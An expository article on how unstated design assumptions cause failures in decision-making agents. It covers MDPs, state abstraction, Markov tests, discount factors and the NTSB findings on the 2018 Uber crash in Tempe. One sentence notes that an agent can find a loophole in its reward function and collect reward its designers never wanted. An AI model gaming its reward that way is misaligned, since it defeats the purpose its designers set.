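# Design assumptions in decision-making agents and the failures caused by factors left out of the design

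## How an agent comes to rest on assumptions

A decision-making agent is software that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a delivery robot's route planner or a language model that books travel. The agent consists of the algorithms, models and data used to choose those actions. The hardware that runs them is outside the agent, as are the streets or websites where its actions take effect. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, likewise treats everything outside the agent as its environment.

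An agent's designers must make many choices in advance, such as which features of the world it will represent and how long it may compute before acting. Each choice depends on assumptions about the conditions in which the agent will be used. A *design assumption* is a condition that must hold in operation for the agent to perform as its designers intended. Some assumptions concern things in the agent's model, such as the usual traffic on a road. Others concern *unmodelled factors*, which affect the outcome but are missing from the agent's state, model, objective and data, so the agent cannot take them into account however good its algorithm is.

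### The agent as a model and a solver

Many agents combine a model, which describes the task in simplified form, with a solver, an algorithm that uses the model to work out what to do. The most widely used model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how an agent can assess its own competence, explains MDPs with a deliberately simple example. A driverless truck carries doughnuts across a road network to a customer. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the doughnuts if it meets the truck. The agent can estimate the gang's location from the readings of unattended ground sensors. A human dispatcher can cancel the run before it starts but does not steer the truck.

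An MDP of this task has five parts:

- $S$, the set of states. A state here is a pair of positions, the truck's and the gang's.
- $A$, the set of actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back, stay put.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition probabilities. They give the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and so they contain everything the model has about how the gang moves.
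- $r(s, a)$, the reward for a step. Israelsen and colleagues set it at −100 for each step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches the truck and +1000 if the truck arrives uncaught. They picked the numbers arbitrarily, to express an order of preference.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now.

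The definition itself assumes that transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is the Markov property, and it makes the state "a sufficient summary of the past", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it. If the gang rides more aggressively after two failed ambushes, a pair of positions is no longer a sufficient summary.

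A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state. The *value function* of a policy gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_t = \pi(s_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by probability. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one such policy.

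Finding that policy is the solver's job. Value iteration, the classic exact solver, starts from a guess at the value of every state and then corrects the guesses by sweeping through all the states again and again:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \right]$$

The new value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The sweeps converge on the optimal values, but they have to visit every state-action pair, which soon takes a lot of computation. A network of 50 junctions gives 2,500 joint positions of truck and gang, hence 12,500 pairs, and the count grows with the square of the number of junctions. Engineers therefore use approximate solvers for large problems. Monte Carlo tree search, one of the most popular, simulates possible futures from the current state and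 examines only the states it can reach from there. It gives better answers the longer it runs.

A small example with invented figures shows how much these numbers can affect the optimal policy. Suppose the truck can take a short road, three steps long, on which the gang catches it at the end one time in five, or a safe road of six steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short road is worth about 285 and the safe road about 356, so the optimal policy is to take the safe road. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are about 166 and 63, so the optimal policy is to take the short road, even though the roads and the gang are the same. A designer who chose 0.9 because it is a common setting has also chosen, perhaps without noticing, how much danger the truck will accept to save three steps.

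An ordinary MDP also requires the agent to know the full state at every step, including the gang's position, which nobody knows in the story. That is reasonable if reliable sensors cover the whole network. Otherwise, the agent needs a richer model that assigns probabilities to the gang's possible positions, and a still richer one if the truck's own position is uncertain. Israelsen and colleagues use the plain MDP for simplicity, which is fair for an illustration, but using it in a real truck would mean assuming that the sensors provide the full state.

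### Factors considered and factors not considered

Israelsen and colleagues explain why designs leave things out using *bounded rationality*, Herbert Simon's term for decision-making under limits of information, time and computing power. A decision-maker under such limits cannot compare all possible futures, so it settles for a course of action that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to recent agents that generate and revise their own plans, and concludes that whether a decision was correct may depend on the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. By that standard, a truck that drives into an ambush no sensor had detected may have decided well, even though it lost its cargo.

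Machines are boundedly rational, and so are the people who design them. Israelsen and colleagues conclude from this that the factors affecting any task fall into two groups, those that designers explicitly considered before deployment and those that they did not. This division is trivial, but the premises also imply that for any real-world task designers will miss some factors, and that more diligence would reduce the number but not to zero. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 2013), which goes back to a 1991 keynote address, had made much the same observation about practical environments, which can develop in far more ways than any decision structured in advance allows for.

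For the truck, the considered factors include how it normally moves through the network, that the gang exists, and how the gang typically behaves. The unconsidered factors could easily include how unusual weather affects the ground sensors and whether the truck has enough computing power to find a safe route in every situation.

The agent's state is also distinct from its surroundings, which Israelsen and colleagues call the context. The state contains the variables the agent works with, in this case the two positions. Everything else that matters belongs to the context, including the particular road network, the make of the sensors, the temperature of the processor, humidity and traffic. Rain that blinds a sensor is part of the context, as is heat that slows the processor so much that its decision arrives after the truck has passed the junction. Neither appears in the MDP, so the solver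 returns the same policy regardless of rain or heat.

Designers can consider a factor and still leave it out of the state. They may know that processors overheat, decide that this one will not, and omit temperature. Adding ten bands of processor temperature and four kinds of weather would multiply the small network's 12,500 pairs by forty, to 500,000. By leaving temperature out, the designers avoid computing what happens when the processor overheats, but they have to assume that it will not.

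Leaving factors out of a design is often harmless and sometimes right. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a driverless car at a pedestrian crossing. The car must slow down if people want to cross, regardless of how many there are or what colour their shirts are. But if the car also has the goal of saving time, the number of people becomes relevant, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker. Rakow defines information as relevant if the system could not do equally well without it. Whether an omission is safe therefore depends on the system's goal, which changes more easily after deployment than its software does.

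A truck-driving agent that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies under similar circumstances, since the cargo does not change the difficulty of the task. Israelsen and colleagues contrast this with demands that arrive after the design is finished: using as little fuel as possible, avoiding potholes, and obeying every speed limit. Each would affect a different part of the MDP. The rewards contain no term for fuel, so the optimal route may waste it. The state does not include road surface, so the policy treats a broken road like a smooth one. A truck that obeys the speed limits covers less ground in a time step than the transition probabilities assume, while the gang, which is not bound by them, gains on it. In all three cases, the agent would still solve the original problem correctly.

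### Stated or unstated, true or false

Whether anyone stated an assumption is separate from whether it holds in operation, though the two are easy to confuse. An assumption is *explicit* if somebody stated it and *implicit* if it follows from a design choice but nobody stated it. Either kind can be true or false, and an implicit assumption may be true for years. The truck example can illustrate all four combinations.

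| | Holds in operation | Fails in operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | The designers wrote that the truck fits on every road in the network, and it does. | The designers wrote that the ground sensors locate the gang accurately. Heavy rain distorts the readings, and the agent plans around a gang that is somewhere else. |
| **Unstated** | Nobody wrote that the processor must stay cool enough to plan in time. The morning is mild, and it does. | Nobody wrote that every road on the map must be open. The city closed a bridge overnight, and the agent's route crosses it. |

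The processor case deserves particular attention because nothing goes wrong at first. While deliveries succeed, nobody has a reason to look for the condition they depend on, and in August the same truck with the same software stops meeting it. The distorted sensor readings do more visible harm, but an engineer who later checks the design documents can find the false assumption written there, which isn't possible for the processor.

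Software engineers encountered implicit and invalid assumptions long before the present generation of agents. *Review and Challenges of Assumptions in Software Development* (2011) identifies the two together as a key reason software projects fail. Lehman (2005), in *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution*, distinguishes them. Software embeds assumptions explicitly or implicitly, he argues, and both kinds gradually become invalid as the world changes. *Synergy between Machine/Deep Learning and Software Engineering* (2020), drawing on a review of 891 studies, adds that an assumption about a learned model can be valid for one dataset and invalid for another.

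Assumptions cannot always be classified as simply true or false, even when developers have left a trace of them in a project's files. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (2024), which found 3,084 assumptions in the files of nine deep-learning frameworks, needed four labels for their validity: valid, invalid, conditional and unknown.

Recent papers on agents built from language models describe unstated assumptions that hold in one deployment and fail in another. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for blind and visually impaired people, identifies three assumptions that developers make: users can quickly check what the agent has produced, often by looking at it; mistakes are visible and users can correct them; and user and agent see the same surroundings. These may well be true for most sighted users, but a blind user may have no practical way to check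 the output and may depend on the agent to describe the surroundings. The paper argues that stating the assumptions would not be enough, because the agents would still lack suitable safety margins and rules for when to abstain. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the analysis of satellite images. Many agent designs rely on tools working independently of one another, actions being reversible and errors showing up where they occur. These assumptions are often reasonable for browsing the web or running code, but several fail in satellite data processing, where each step depends on the state that earlier steps left behind.

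### From a proof about the model to the truck on the road

Designers sometimes prove that an agent will behave well. What they prove, they prove of the model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on systems in which software controls physical equipment, set out exactly what has to be true for such a proof to tell anyone something about the deployed machine:

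$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

The sign $\models$ means "satisfies", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The letters stand for the following:

- $m$ is the model, here the truck's MDP.
- $x$ is the material that designers used offline, such as training data, calibration logs or a neural network trained beforehand. For the truck it might be the records of past gang movements from which they estimated the transition probabilities.
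- $\hat{G}$ is the abstract guarantee, a property of the model and its material. An example would be: under this policy the truck arrives uncaught with a probability of at least 0.9.
- $w$ is the real system, the truck with its sensors and processor.
- $e$ is the environment that it meets in operation: these roads, this weather, this gang.
- $G$ is the operational guarantee, the corresponding property of the real system in its real environment. Observation can refute it.
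- $u$ is the whole configuration $(w, e, m, x)$, the real side and the design side together.
- $A$ is the assumption. It concerns $u$ because it has to connect the two sides, for instance by requiring that the real gang move with the probabilities in the model and that the sensors report its true position.

If the model has the property and the assumption holds, the real truck has the property too. Without the assumption, the proof is still correct for the MDP but has no bearing on any truck. Li and colleagues require that an assumption could turn out to be either true or false. They therefore left out of their survey phrases such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. Their example is the assumption of no *distribution shift*, which means that the data the system meets in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data its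 designers used to build and calibrate it. Statistical tests can check this assumption, and when it fails, designers can no longer trust the error rates they calculated from the old data.

The formula is a one-way implication, so if $A$ is false, $G$ may be either true or false. Li and colleagues elsewhere call an assumption "a necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold, which can mislead. If $A$ were strictly necessary for $G$, a broken assumption would prove that the property fails. Under the formula, the assumption is necessary only to the argument for the property. A truck whose sensors have failed has lost its guarantee but may still deliver the doughnuts. Israelsen and colleagues likewise allow that the truck could "get lucky" if, say, the motorcycles break down. They expect that a broken assumption usually lowers the chance of success, often drastically, but they treat this as a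 premise and give no measured rate.

A record of successful deliveries does not show that the design assumptions held. Some runs may have succeeded even though an assumption had failed, and an operator who treats each delivery as confirmation will then grow more confident in that assumption.

An agent can fail even when every assumption of its design holds. It can find a loophole in its reward function and collect reward in a way that its designers never wanted, or the task may be too hard. Israelsen and colleagues used value iteration to compute an optimal policy for one instance of the truck problem, then simulated it 10,000 times in that same environment. To break even on reward, the truck had to arrive uncaught within ten time steps. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than it got through. They then varied the road network and kept the rewards and solution method the same. In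 a network where the truck had no way past the gang, it had no chance of delivering even under the optimal policy. Its prospects were much better in a network with several escape routes and several paths to the customer.

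## State variables and what the agent cannot tell apart

An agent can respond differently to two situations only if its state variables differ between them. The doughnut truck, whose state leaves out the weather, treats a dry morning and a thunderstorm alike. Researchers call this merging of situations *state abstraction*. They describe it with a function, written $\phi$, that assigns each detailed situation to one agent state. In the notation of Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman's *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), the agent then acts as follows:

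$$\pi_{GA}(s) = \pi_A^{*}(\phi(s))$$

Here $s$ is a state of the detailed or "ground" MDP, $\pi_A^{*}$ is the optimal policy of the smaller, abstract MDP, and $\pi_{GA}$ is the agent's behaviour when it applies that policy in the ground MDP. If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, the agent behaves the same way in both states, however good its solver is.

The abstract MDP needs its own rewards and transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues compute them as weighted averages over the situations that $\phi$ merges. They allow any weights that add up to one within a group, so the same abstraction can produce many different abstract MDPs, as *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Designers who estimate the averages from test runs weight each situation by how often it occurred in those runs. They thereby assume, usually without saying so, that the mix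 of situations will stay the same after deployment.

### A robot at a crossing

An invented example shows what happens when the mix changes. A delivery robot has to cross a street, and its state at the kerb records only nearby cars. When it sees none, crossing is safe 99.9% of the time in good visibility and 90% of the time in poor visibility. A crossing fails if a car has to brake hard for the robot. In the test district, visibility is poor for 10% of crossings, which gives a failure rate of

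$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0109$$

or 1.09%. The robot then moves to a foggy harbour town, where visibility is poor for 60% of crossings:

$$0.4 \times 0.001 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.0604$$

Failures are now more than five times as common, at 6.04%, yet the robot's states look just as they did before.

The change can also make the robot's policy wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful crossing, −20 for a failed one and 0 for waiting. If the failure probability is $p$, the expected reward for crossing is $1 - 21p$, which is about 0.98 in good visibility and −1.1 in poor visibility. A robot that could measure visibility would therefore wait for the fog to lift, but this robot has to act the same way in both conditions. In the test district, the expected reward for crossing averages 0.77, and the optimal abstract policy is always to cross. In the harbour town, it averages −0.27,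 and the robot would do better never to cross. Never crossing becomes the better policy when visibility is poor for more than about 47% of crossings, but a robot that keeps its old policy will continue to cross.

With a visibility reading, the robot could have earned 0.39 per attempt in the harbour town. It falls short of that by 0.66. No policy without the reading can earn more than zero there, so merging the two kinds of visibility accounts for 0.39 of the shortfall. The other 0.27 comes from weights that no longer match the town.

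### How a missing variable breaks the Markov assumption

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, write the Markov property, which every MDP assumes, for an agent state $z$ as

$$\Pr(z_{t+1}, r_t \mid z_t, a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1}, r_t \mid z_t, a_t, \ldots, z_0, a_0)$$

The left side uses only the present state and action, and the right side uses the whole history.

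For the robot they are not equal, because fog lasts. Suppose a crossing in the test district has just failed. Poor visibility accounts for 1 percentage point of the 1.09% failure rate, so the chance that the robot is in fog is now about 92%. If the fog is still there at the next street, the next crossing has about a 9.2% chance of failing, over eight times the average. A robot that remembered the failure should wait, but the state "no cars nearby" doesn't record it, so the robot crosses.

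Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* that, under the Markov assumption, some policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. When the assumption fails, an agent that ignores the past may collect less reward than an agent with a memory could.

A state can have the Markov property and still merge safe situations with dangerous ones. If visibility changed at random before every crossing, past failures would not help the robot predict the next one. The state would then have the Markov property, but the robot would still cross in fog.

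### How much value an abstraction can lose

Merging states does no harm if the differences between them do not matter. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) presents a framework for exact abstraction, which merges states only when certain quantities are equal. One such quantity is the optimal action value $Q^{*}(s,a)$, the total discounted reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. If the merged states have equal optimal action values for every action, the agent loses no value.

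Two real situations are seldom exactly equal, so Abel and colleagues relaxed the requirement. They let $\phi$ merge two states if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, and proved that for every state $s$

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_{GA}}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The left side is the value the agent loses by acting on the abstract policy instead of the best detailed one. The proof assumes that the MDP is finite, that rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1, that the discount factor is below 1, and that the agent solves the abstract MDP exactly. The guarantee holds for any weights, so it would still hold if the agent moved to a foggier town, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small.

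How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends heavily on the discount factor. No policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a bound above that is uninformative. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $200\varepsilon$ and the maximum value is 10, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it must be below 0.005. The crossing robot does not meet even the 0.05 limit, because crossing in good visibility is worth about 0.1 more than crossing in poor visibility when its rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

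Designers who do not know the optimal action values can compare rewards and transition probabilities instead, but the corresponding bound is far weaker:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of detailed states. For the truck's 2,500 joint positions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is empty unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00000002. A more recent result, in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers agents that start from situations absent from their training. It splits the loss into one error that comes from the abstraction and another that comes from estimating on different starting situations.

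All of these bounds concern differences that somebody could in principle calculate. To find $\varepsilon$ for visibility, the robot's designers would need a detailed model that includes visibility. The bounds therefore help designers who leave a variable out on purpose and want to know how much worse the agent could perform, but not designers who never thought of the variable, because they have no $\varepsilon$ to put into the formula.

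### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

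Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane, and from the positions it had recorded since the object last changed class. This is how it represented the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
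|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
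| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software began a one-second delay before any emergency response. At 0.2 seconds it sounded a warning and started to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

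The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed to predict her path, partly because it dropped an object's motion history whenever the object's class changed. That design works if the class stays stable long enough for a new history to build up, but here it kept changing. As a result, the predictor received the same input for a woman who had been walking steadily across the road for three seconds as it would have for an object that had just appeared at the same spot, and more than once it treated her as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when an object's class changes.

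The software also did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only while it continued to class that person as a pedestrian. The design therefore assumed that people cross at crosswalks or that the software recognises them consistently when they do not, and in Tempe both assumptions were false. Uber's staff knew that people crossed elsewhere, since operators' training covered jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. But neither the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips along this route nor ten years of records for the stretch of road, which listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries, had forced Uber to address this gap. After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal.

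Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they feared that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or an increase in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the car travelled about 60 feet while the software checked the hazard. The operator could take over, but she got no alert when the delay began. This design assumed that a real emergency would leave a second to spare or that the operator would use it. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise the car slowed only gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

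Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented this collision. The software limited how quickly braking could increase, so braking took about 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³, and let the software brake to reduce the force of an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

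Uber's design assumed that the operator would be watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak supervision by the state of Arizona among the contributing factors. It also concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, which makes the assumption doubtful for any operator. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos. Uber later restored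 the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber has since kept Volvo's system active. Uber also replayed the crash with its own software of September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version differed from the old one in several ways, so the replay cannot show how much the missing goal, the lost history and the unstable classes each contributed to the crash.

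### Adding variables or memory, and what it costs

Uber's repairs to its predictions illustrate two general remedies. Designers can add something to the agent's representation, as Uber did with the new goal, or let the agent keep more of the past.

For the crossing robot, the obvious addition is a visibility reading. In the test district it would raise the average value of an attempt from 0.77 to 0.88, because the robot would wait in fog. But the designers now have to estimate two failure rates instead of one. They need about 100 foggy crossings, and so 1,000 crossings in all, to see ten failures in poor visibility, and about 10,000 crossings to see ten in good visibility. They also have to assume that the visibility sensor works.

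Adding variables, such as temperature and weather for the truck, multiplies the number of states, and the robot will rarely visit most of the new ones. Many learning algorithms need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of states, but Abel and colleagues note that the number of states grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables. If an agent learns its own representation from data, its designers don't have to choose the variables, but the agent can also merge situations it should distinguish.

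Memory can replace a missing variable if the agent can infer that variable from past observations. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) showed this in CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The full state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. With all four, the agent scored 500. When Mysore hid the velocities and retrained the agent, it scored 43. An agent that received the current positions and those from the two previous observations scored 500 again, because it could infer the velocities from the changes in position.

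The number of possible histories also grows quickly with their length. With ten possible observations and five actions, there are 25,000 different sequences of three observations and the two actions between them. Allen and colleagues observe that the resources a model needs to use the full history grow exponentially with its length. Engineers therefore often use a recurrent neural network, which compresses the past into a memory of fixed size. The network has to learn what to remember, and it may learn badly. In one of Allen and colleagues' tasks, a robot must remember which rocks it has sampled. Ordinary recurrent agents soon learned to leave at once for a small, certain reward and never learned to do better.

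### Testing whether a state is Markov

Shi and colleagues devised a statistical test that designers can use to decide how much history to include in a state. It uses two learned predictors, one that predicts the next measurements from the current state and one that predicts the previous measurements from it. Their errors should be unrelated if the current state contains all the relevant information, so related errors suggest that the past contains information the state lacks. In that case, the designer adds another step of history to the state and repeats the test until it no longer rejects the Markov assumption.

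Shi and colleagues applied this to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state for each hour consisted of blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the dose of insulin. The test rejected states with one, two or three hours of data, with p-values of 0, 0 and 0.001 against a threshold of 0.01. It did not reject four hours, where the p-value was 0.068. The researchers then computed a policy for each length of history from half the patients and estimated its value on the other half, over all 20 ways of splitting the group:

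| Hours of history | Estimated value (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −90.82 |
| 2 | −57.53 |
| 3 | −63.77 |
| 4 | −52.57 |
| 5 to 10 | between −65.08 and −54.85 |

Four hours of history worked best, as the test had suggested. Longer histories did worse, which fits the researchers' warning that too many past measurements make a policy noisy. The evidence for exactly four hours is thin, but the case for using more than one is much stronger. Most of the gain came with the second hour, the later differences go up and down, and nobody tried the policies on patients.

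Sometimes no fixed length of history is enough. In the Tiger problem, a textbook puzzle, an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In Shi and colleagues' version, it hears correctly 70% of the time, and every further sound adds a little evidence. In almost all settings, with up to ten steps of history, the test rejected the Markov assumption in well over half of the simulated datasets at a 10% significance level. When the researchers added the tiger's true location to the state, rejections fell to about the rate expected from chance.

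Allen and colleagues detect missing memory differently, by comparing two ways of estimating value. In their example, an agent starts on a blue or a red square in a T-shaped maze, walks down a corridor and turns up or down at the end. The reward is up after a blue start and down after a red one, but the agent sees only the colour of the square it is on. Suppose its policy is to go up two times in three. Monte Carlo estimation averages the rewards that followed each start, and correctly gives blue a higher value than red. One-step temporal-difference learning estimates each square's value from the value of the next one. Both starts lead into a corridor that looks the same, so this method gives them the same value. The gap between the two estimates, which Allen and colleagues call the lambda discrepancy, shows that the agent lacks memory it needs.

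Allen and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every MDP, and that if any policy produces a gap in a given task, almost every policy does. In some partially observable tasks, however, no policy produces a gap. In one example they constructed, the agent sees two colours in turn and must judge whether they match, and the rewards cancel so that the gap is always zero. Giving the agent one randomly set bit of memory is nearly always enough to make the gap appear. They also trained recurrent agents to shrink the gap, and these agents beat ordinary recurrent agents in all four of their large test problems, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man.

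Mysore's score is simpler to compute but less reliable. A flexible model first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A linear model then predicts the remaining error, once with and once without two earlier steps. The score is the fraction of error that the earlier steps remove, so 0 means that history does not improve the prediction. In CartPole, on data from a trained agent, the score was 0.00 with the full state and 0.42 with hidden velocities. On data from an agent that acted at random, the score with hidden velocities was only 0.002, so a designer who tested early would have missed the problem.

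Mysore also added noise to the observations of agents in 16 combinations of task and algorithm, and increased how much each error depended on the previous one. The score should have risen with this dependence, but it rose in seven combinations, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. In the simpler tasks, the flexible model had apparently learned the pattern of the noise, which left nothing for the linear model to detect. Agents trained under the strongest noise received significantly less reward in 13 of the 16 combinations, so a low score can coincide with a serious loss of reward. Some of that loss may come from the size of the noise, which grew with the dependence.

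Even a perfect test of the Markov property would miss some omitted variables. Allen and colleagues prove that if merged situations always occur in a fixed proportion, the process is equivalent to an MDP, so there is no violation to detect. A crossing robot whose visibility changed at random before each attempt would pass the Markov test both in the test district, where 1.09% of its crossings fail, and in the harbour town, where 6.04% fail. A test also cannot detect a variable that stayed constant throughout the recordings, however much history it uses. For example, recordings made only in clear weather cannot show that fog matters.

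## Solver parameters, thresholds and the conditions they presuppose

An agent whose state includes every important variable can still act badly if its designers choose the wrong solver parameters. These include the discount factor, how many futures the agent simulates before it acts, and how unsure it must be before it asks a person for help. Engineers usually tune them by trying several values and keeping the one that does best in tests. But the best value depends on the test conditions, such as how far away the dangers were, how fast the processor ran and how quickly somebody answered the agent's questions. An engineer who keeps the value after deployment assumes that those conditions will continue. Israelsen and colleagues therefore count the choice of solver parameters among the places where design assumptions enter an agent.

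### The discount factor and the planning horizon

The discount factor determines how much a distant event affects a decision made now. Suppose an action leads to a penalty of 1000 sixty steps later. With the two common settings of 0.90 and 0.99, the penalty counts today as

$$1000 \times 0.90^{60} \approx 1.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1000 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 547$$

With 0.90, the agent would accept the penalty to avoid a cost of 2 now. Engineers often summarise the setting as a planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 steps for 0.90 and 100 for 0.99. Consequences beyond the horizon still count, but with 0.90 they count for little after a few dozen steps, so a designer who chooses that value is assuming that an action's important consequences arrive by then. $\gamma$ can also represent the chance that the task continues after each step. A value of 0.90 then suits a task with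 a 10% chance of ending at every step and is wrong for a delivery that nearly always runs to completion.

In the earlier doughnut truck example, the agent took the dangerous short road with a discount factor of 0.90 and the safe road with 0.99. The switch comes at about 0.961, and raising the discount factor further does not change the choice. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call such a point the Blackwell discount factor. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has one, but calculating it requires the true model of the task, which designers seldom have.

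### Why a shorter horizon can be better

If the model is accurate, a longer planning horizon only adds computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a longer horizon can also produce a worse policy when designers have estimated the model from limited data. They distinguish two discount factors. The task's own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is used to measure how well a policy performs. The solver plans with the other, $\gamma$, which can be lower.

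A lower planning value helps because it limits overfitting to accidents in the data. A solver looks for the policy with the highest value in the estimated model, and some policies look good only because the estimates are wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted how many policies could be optimal if the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can be anything. With a planning value of 0, only the policy that takes the best immediate reward in every state can be optimal, provided there are no ties. The number never falls as $\gamma$ rises, and near 1 it reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ unless every state offers the maximum reward. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A higher planning value therefore gives the solver more chances to pick a policy that benefits from an error.

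Jiang and colleagues then proved a bound on the planning loss, the largest amount of value that the agent loses in any state compared with the best policy:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each state-action pair, $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term bounds the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so the best $\gamma$ for planning is usually an intermediate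 value that rises as data accumulate. The bound is too loose to use for choosing that value. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term alone is $90R_{\max}$, when the largest loss any policy can have is $100R_{\max}$.

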